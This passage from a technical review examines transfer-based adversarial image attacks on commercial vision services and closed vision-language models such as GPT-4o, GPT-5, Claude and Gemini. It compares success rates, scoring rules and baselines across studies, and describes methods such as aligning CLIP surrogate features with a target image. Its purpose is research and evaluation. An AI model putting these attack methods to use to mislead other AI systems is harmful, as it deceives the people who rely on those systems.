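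Interference and shared non-robust features both predict that models will agree on wrong labels, so this agreement can't distinguish between them. Ilyas's training experiment is more informative. If the perturbations had worked only through interference, the new classifier would have learned to associate "deer" with a mixture of unrelated patterns, which should barely help it recognise real deer. Its accuracy of 43.7% is strong evidence that those perturbations didn't work through interference alone. Interference could still have contributed, and it might account for more of the transfer in other attacks.

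A direct test would use small networks and artificial data, so that the experimenter knows every feature and can control which ones overlap. If transfer between two networks increased with the similarity of their overlaps while the data stayed the same, interference would be the likely cause.

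## Tests on commercial systems and vision-language models

Someone testing transfer on a commercial image-recognition service can send it pictures and read the answers, but can't inspect the model. The company doesn't publish its training data, and the service's labels differ from ImageNet's. The service returns several labels for each picture, usually with confidence scores. It may resize, compress or filter an upload before the picture reaches the model, and the company may replace the model without notice. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* points out that Amazon, for example, says it continues to learn from new images. A test repeated a year later may therefore attack a different model under the same name.

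When testing a commercial service, experimenters have to decide which of its labels count as the true class or the target class. They also have no white-box success rate on the victim model to compare with the transfer rate.

### Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

Liu and colleagues sent their 2016 adversarial examples to Clarifai, a company that sells image classification. They judged that Clarifai had labelled all 100 original photographs correctly. They tested two sets of targeted examples, one made on VGG-16 alone and the other on an ensemble of four models. Of the VGG-16 examples, 57% got labels unrelated to the true class, and 2% got labels close to the target class. For the ensemble examples, the figures were 76% and 18%.

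The ensemble examples had larger perturbations, with an RMSD of about 31 compared with 24, which may explain some of the difference in errors. Liu and colleagues ran their noise test only on local models, where noise with an RMSD of about 24 caused errors on 15% to 33% of the images. Some of the errors behind the 57% and 76% could therefore come from general damage to the images, but how many is unknown. The 18% is better evidence of transfer, because general damage is unlikely to get a dog sled labeled as something like its assigned target, a rose hip.

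Judging whether an answer is "close to the target class" is subjective because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's. For the dog sled, Clarifai returned "cherry", "branch", "fruit", "food" and "season". It returned "sea seal" and "ocean" for a pug with the target "sea lion", and "window" and "wall" for a viaduct with the target "window screen". A strict judge might accept only the pug. The same examples had a targeted rate of 38% on the ResNet-152 that Liu and colleagues had left out of the ensemble, where the label had to match exactly.

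Zhao, Liu and Larson used a more explicit rule for success in their 2021 test on Google Cloud Vision. They ran their attacks for 300 steps on four surrogates of different designs, then sent the service adversarial versions of 100 images it had originally recognised. A targeted attack succeeded if the target class was in the top ten answers, and an untargeted attack succeeded if the correct class was not. They treated classes with similar meanings as the same.

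| Loss | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51% | 7% |
| Po+Trip | 44% | 8% |
| Logit loss | 51% | 18% |

Cross-entropy and the logit loss removed the correct class equally often, but the logit loss produced the target more than twice as often. The 18% rate comes from 100 images, so its 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 27%. Clarifai's rate was also 18%, but this is a coincidence, because one study judged the answers by eye and the other accepted a match with any of ten answers.

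Like the top-5 rule on ImageNet, the top-ten rule favours the targeted attack over the untargeted one, so the gap between the two rates is hard to interpret.

### A larger study of four services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao and colleagues ran a much larger test on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They made 36,000 adversarial examples from 200 photographs in ten ImageNet classes, using 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack.

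One of their photographs shows why ordinary scoring fails on such services. Rekognition labelled a picture of a baseball "sports" (91.7%), "sphere" (86.7%) and "baseball" (78.9%). All three are reasonable, but a top-1 rule would count the answer as an error. Mao and colleagues scored the answers in three steps:

1. They read each service's answers to the unaltered photographs and listed by hand the labels that fit each of the ten classes.
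2. They discarded answers below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, whose scores tend to be lower.
3. They counted an example as misclassified if none of the remaining answers fitted the true class, and as matched if at least one fitted the wrong label that the surrogate had given.

The table gives the average rates for ResNet surrogates over all attacks and training methods.

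| Service | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

On Alibaba's service, the matching rate is higher than the misclassification rate. This is possible only because the service can return several labels for one picture, including both the true class and the surrogate's wrong label. The thresholds and label lists also differ between services, and Mao and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the companies.

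This study presents the matching rates as a correction to Liu and colleagues' finding that target labels almost never transfer between single models. The two results are compatible, because Liu's targets were remote classes picked by hand. Here, the "target" is whatever label the surrogate gives the finished example, even if the attack was untargeted, and the surrogate has only ten labels. Two targeted attacks that search for the smallest sufficient change had matching rates about 4.5 percentage points lower than untargeted PGD.

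The rates are clearly above zero but may not be above chance, since a service that returns several broad labels may sometimes match the surrogate's wrong label by chance. Measuring how often the service's labels for the unaltered photographs match those same wrong labels would give a baseline.

Mao and colleagues ran something close to a noise control for the misclassification rate, although they used it to study perturbation size. Without using gradients, they changed every pixel value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, up or down at random, and redrew the pattern up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. The resulting images were misclassified at rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon, all well above the averages in the table. The noise was large, with an RMSD of about 25, and selecting patterns that fooled the surrogate may have raised these rates.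 Even so, an untargeted rate of 20% on a commercial service is weak evidence of shared features unless the perturbation is much smaller than this noise.

Some changes to the surrogate moved the two rates in opposite directions. Starting from a network pretrained on all of ImageNet lowered the misclassification rate by about 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by about 2.0. Mao and colleagues suggest that a better-trained surrogate gives a more accurate direction towards the target class, even if its boundary around the true class is less like the victim's.

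They also tested whether attacks succeeded more often on the services when the surrogate was more confident in its wrong label. Success reliably increased with the wrong label's lead in probability, but not with its lead in logits, the margin κ that Carlini and Wagner had used.

### Scoring an answer in free text

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in words and has no fixed list of labels, so recent studies of GPT, Gemini and Claude models replace the target class with a target image. The attack alters a photograph so that the surrogates' internal features for it resemble those for the target image. It succeeds if the victim model describes the altered photograph as if it were the target.

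Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, scored the description in two ways. One was keyword matching, in which people first wrote a few keywords for each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake". An attack counted as a success if the description matched at least one, more than half, or all of the keywords, depending on the threshold. GPT-4o decided whether a word matched, and the researchers checked 20% of its decisions by hand.

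The other method uses a language model as a judge. The victim model describes both the altered photograph and the target image, and the judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the rating exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the original photograph shows a bus and the target image shows a kid eating cake. The victim model describes the altered photograph as "A smiling child sits behind a birthday cake," and the judge gives a similarity of 0.6. Two of the three keywords match if "child" counts as "kid".

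| Rule | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least one keyword | 2 of 3 | success |
| More than half the keywords | 2 of 3 | success |
| All keywords | 2 of 3 | failure |
| Similarity above 0.3 | 0.6 | success |
| Similarity above 0.5 | 0.6 | success |
| Similarity above 0.8 | 0.6 | failure |

If the matcher rejects "child", the second verdict also becomes a failure. If the description had added "next to a red bus", the keyword verdicts would stay the same, even though the model had clearly recognised the original. A targeted success in free text is therefore not always an untargeted success.

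### Rates on closed models

In March 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues reported the following rates for their method, M-Attack, on 100 images at a budget of 16/255. The surrogates were three versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with written descriptions.

| Victim | One keyword | Over half | All keywords | Similarity above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 53% | 15% | 95% |
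| o1 | 83% | 67% | 20% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 53% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% | 3% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 16% | 3% | 37% |

The success rate of over 90% in the paper's title comes from the last column. On GPT-4o, the judge accepted 95 descriptions and only 82 contained a keyword, so it accepted at least 13 that contained none. If the description has to contain every keyword, the success rate falls to 13%.

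Models that reason before they answer, such as o1, did no better than the others. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works only on text and comes after a visual component that the paired models share. Smaller budgets lowered the success rates sharply. At 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, the rates by the judge's score were 26%, 82% and 95% on GPT-4o, and 1%, 5% and 29% on Claude 3.5.

Later papers tested M-Attack on GPT-4o with stricter thresholds. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) reported a success rate of 57.6% with a threshold of 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) reported 22.4% at 0.8 and 6.4% at 0.9. The budget was 16/255 each time, but the image sets differed and OpenAI may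 have changed the model in between, so the threshold may not explain the whole fall from 95%.

The threshold can also change how two victim models compare. With a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack succeeded about three times as often on GPT-4o as on Claude 3.5. In tests by Li, Xu and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5, it succeeded about 16 times as often (57.6% on GPT-4o and 3.5% on Claude 3.5). FOA-Attack scored 37.0% on Claude 3.5 in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), which counted one matching keyword as a success. Li, Xu and colleagues measured 7.3% for the same attack and model.

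The ranking of attacks can depend on how strict the keyword-matching rule is. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* scored several attacks at three levels of strictness. Its own method came first on GPT-5.4 at the loosest and strictest levels but not at the middle one.

### Targeted and untargeted rates together

Li, Xu and colleagues measured targeted and untargeted success rates on 1,000 images. They asked each model to describe the image in one sentence of no more than 20 words. A targeted attack succeeded if the description's similarity to that of the target image was above 0.5, and an untargeted attack succeeded if its similarity to that of the original image was below 0.5. Each cell gives the targeted rate, then the untargeted rate, in percent. MPCAttack is their method.

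| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 0.1 / 7.4 | 0.1 / 5.1 | 0.1 / 36.1 | 0.2 / 5.5 |
| M-Attack | 57.6 / 91.7 | 67.6 / 88.7 | 3.5 / 53.2 | 49.2 / 81.3 |
| MPCAttack | 78.4 / 98.7 | 88.0 / 99.2 | 8.2 / 66.7 | 78.9 / 97.6 |

With MPCAttack, the gap between the targeted and untargeted rates is about 11 points on GPT-5 but 58 points on Claude 3.5. CoA, a weak attack, almost never produced the target, and its untargeted rate was 5% to 7% on three of the models but 36.1% on Claude 3.5. Claude may describe the same picture differently from one request to the next, in which case some of its untargeted "errors" would occur without an attack. This may explain the wider gap. The results have no baseline for unaltered images, but asking each model to describe the same original twice would provide one.

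An untargeted rule could also count a vague description as a success, even though the perturbation may only have made the picture unclear. Li, Zhao and colleagues examined the answers models gave when three earlier attacks failed to produce the target. Up to 29% of the answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 45% to 76% of those from Gemini 2.0, were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

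The measured rate also depends on the reference description. On Flickr30K, a set of photographs with five human-written captions each, Li, Xu and colleagues compared the victim's answer with those captions instead of with the victim's own description of the target. MPCAttack's targeted rate fell to 23.2% on GPT-4o, 24.8% on GPT-5 and 12.9% on Gemini 2.0, but rose to 15.5% on Claude 3.5. Claude had been by far the hardest of the four models to attack, but was now slightly easier than Gemini. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that the rates are generally lower because the five captions describe different aspects of a picture, and one short answer can't cover them all. The photographs also changed, so the captions may not be the only cause.

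### One perturbation on many pictures

A description that matches the target image could depend on a lucky combination of the perturbation and the original picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) tests this by making one perturbation for each target and adding it to many photographs. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 85.5% of the photographs used to make the perturbation and on 61.7% of new ones. An older universal method reached 66.7% and 38.0%, respectively.

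The 61.7% result is good evidence that the perturbation itself contains something GPT-4o associates with the target, since the new photographs were not used to make it. The drop from 85.5% suggests that some of the effect depends on the original picture.

The shared features probably come partly from how the models were trained to process images. Li, Xu and colleagues used three kinds of surrogate: CLIP, a small vision-language model called InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. Leaving out CLIP reduced success the most. They attribute this to how closely CLIP's features resemble those of the visual components in vision-language models. This result also fits the earlier finding that transfer depends heavily on whether two networks were trained in the same way.

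It is easier to check whether a target model is related to a surrogate when the target is open. MPCAttack's targeted success rate was 88.7% on InternVL3-8B, a larger relative of one of its surrogates, and 32.5% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is not related to any of them. Nobody outside the companies that make closed models can tell which of those models are related to a surrogate.

### Why ImageNet rates are not comparable

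Targeted rates of 88.0% on GPT-5 and 54% for an ImageNet attack on a Swin transformer don't show which model is easier to fool, because the two tests define success differently. The ImageNet attack succeeds only if the model outputs one exact label out of 1,000. In free text, an attack succeeds if the model's description is similar enough to the target description, and the experimenter decides how similar it must be.

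Free text also has no fixed chance level. With a random ImageNet target, a wrong answer matches by luck once in 999 times, but in free text, common keywords such as "people" may match by accident. AttackVLM, an early attack, matched at least one keyword on GPT-4o in 7% to 9% of cases but exceeded the judge's threshold in only 2%. Scoring each description against the target of a different picture would show how many of these matches are due to luck.

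The attacks and the tasks differ too. Most of these studies attack several surrogates at once. The target is a complete image with a scene and a background, which gives the victim model many details to mention. The length of the requested answer also affects how many of those details the model can include.

### Visual question answering

A similarity judge is unnecessary when the questions have known answers. In their 2026 study of defences, Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested four local question-answering systems, rather than commercial services, on 500 pictures and questions that all four had answered correctly. The systems shared one language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and differed only in the visual encoder, which turns the picture into features. One encoder was an ordinary CLIP model, and the other three (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP) had been adversarially trained.

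All the attacks were untargeted. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, first at a budget of 4/255 and then at 16/255.

| Surrogate ↓ / Victim → | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0 / 39.6 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| FARE | 2.2 / 31.0 | 13.8 / 34.6 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 11.6 / 33.4 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 / 28.2 | 6.4 / 34.6 | 13.8 / 35.8 | 6.2 / 34.8 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 / 29.8 | 11.8 / 32.6 | 6.0 / 23.8 | 12.8 / 33.2 |

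At 4/255, transfer attacks between the FARE and SimCLIP systems succeeded almost as often as direct attacks. Examples made on FARE fooled the SimCLIP system 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack. Transfer to or from the TeCoA system reached only about half the direct rate. The shared language model makes transfer easier but doesn't fully explain it, because examples made on the ordinary CLIP encoder almost never fooled the other three systems.

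At 16/255, the perturbations made on CLIP caused errors on less than 1% of the questions in the other three systems, so a perturbation of that size does not by itself cause wrong answers. Transfer to the CLIP system is harder to interpret. Examples made on FARE fooled it 2.2% of the time at 4/255 and 31.0% at 16/255, but noise of the same size might account for part of that rise.

Even a direct attack on the CLIP system at 16/255 succeeded on only 39.6% of questions, whereas direct attacks on ordinary classifiers nearly always succeed. A language model can sometimes produce the right answer from the question alone, whatever the picture shows. On yes-or-no questions, as in any task with two labels, the targeted and untargeted rates are the same. For open questions, comparing two systems' wrong answers would show whether they made the same mistake.
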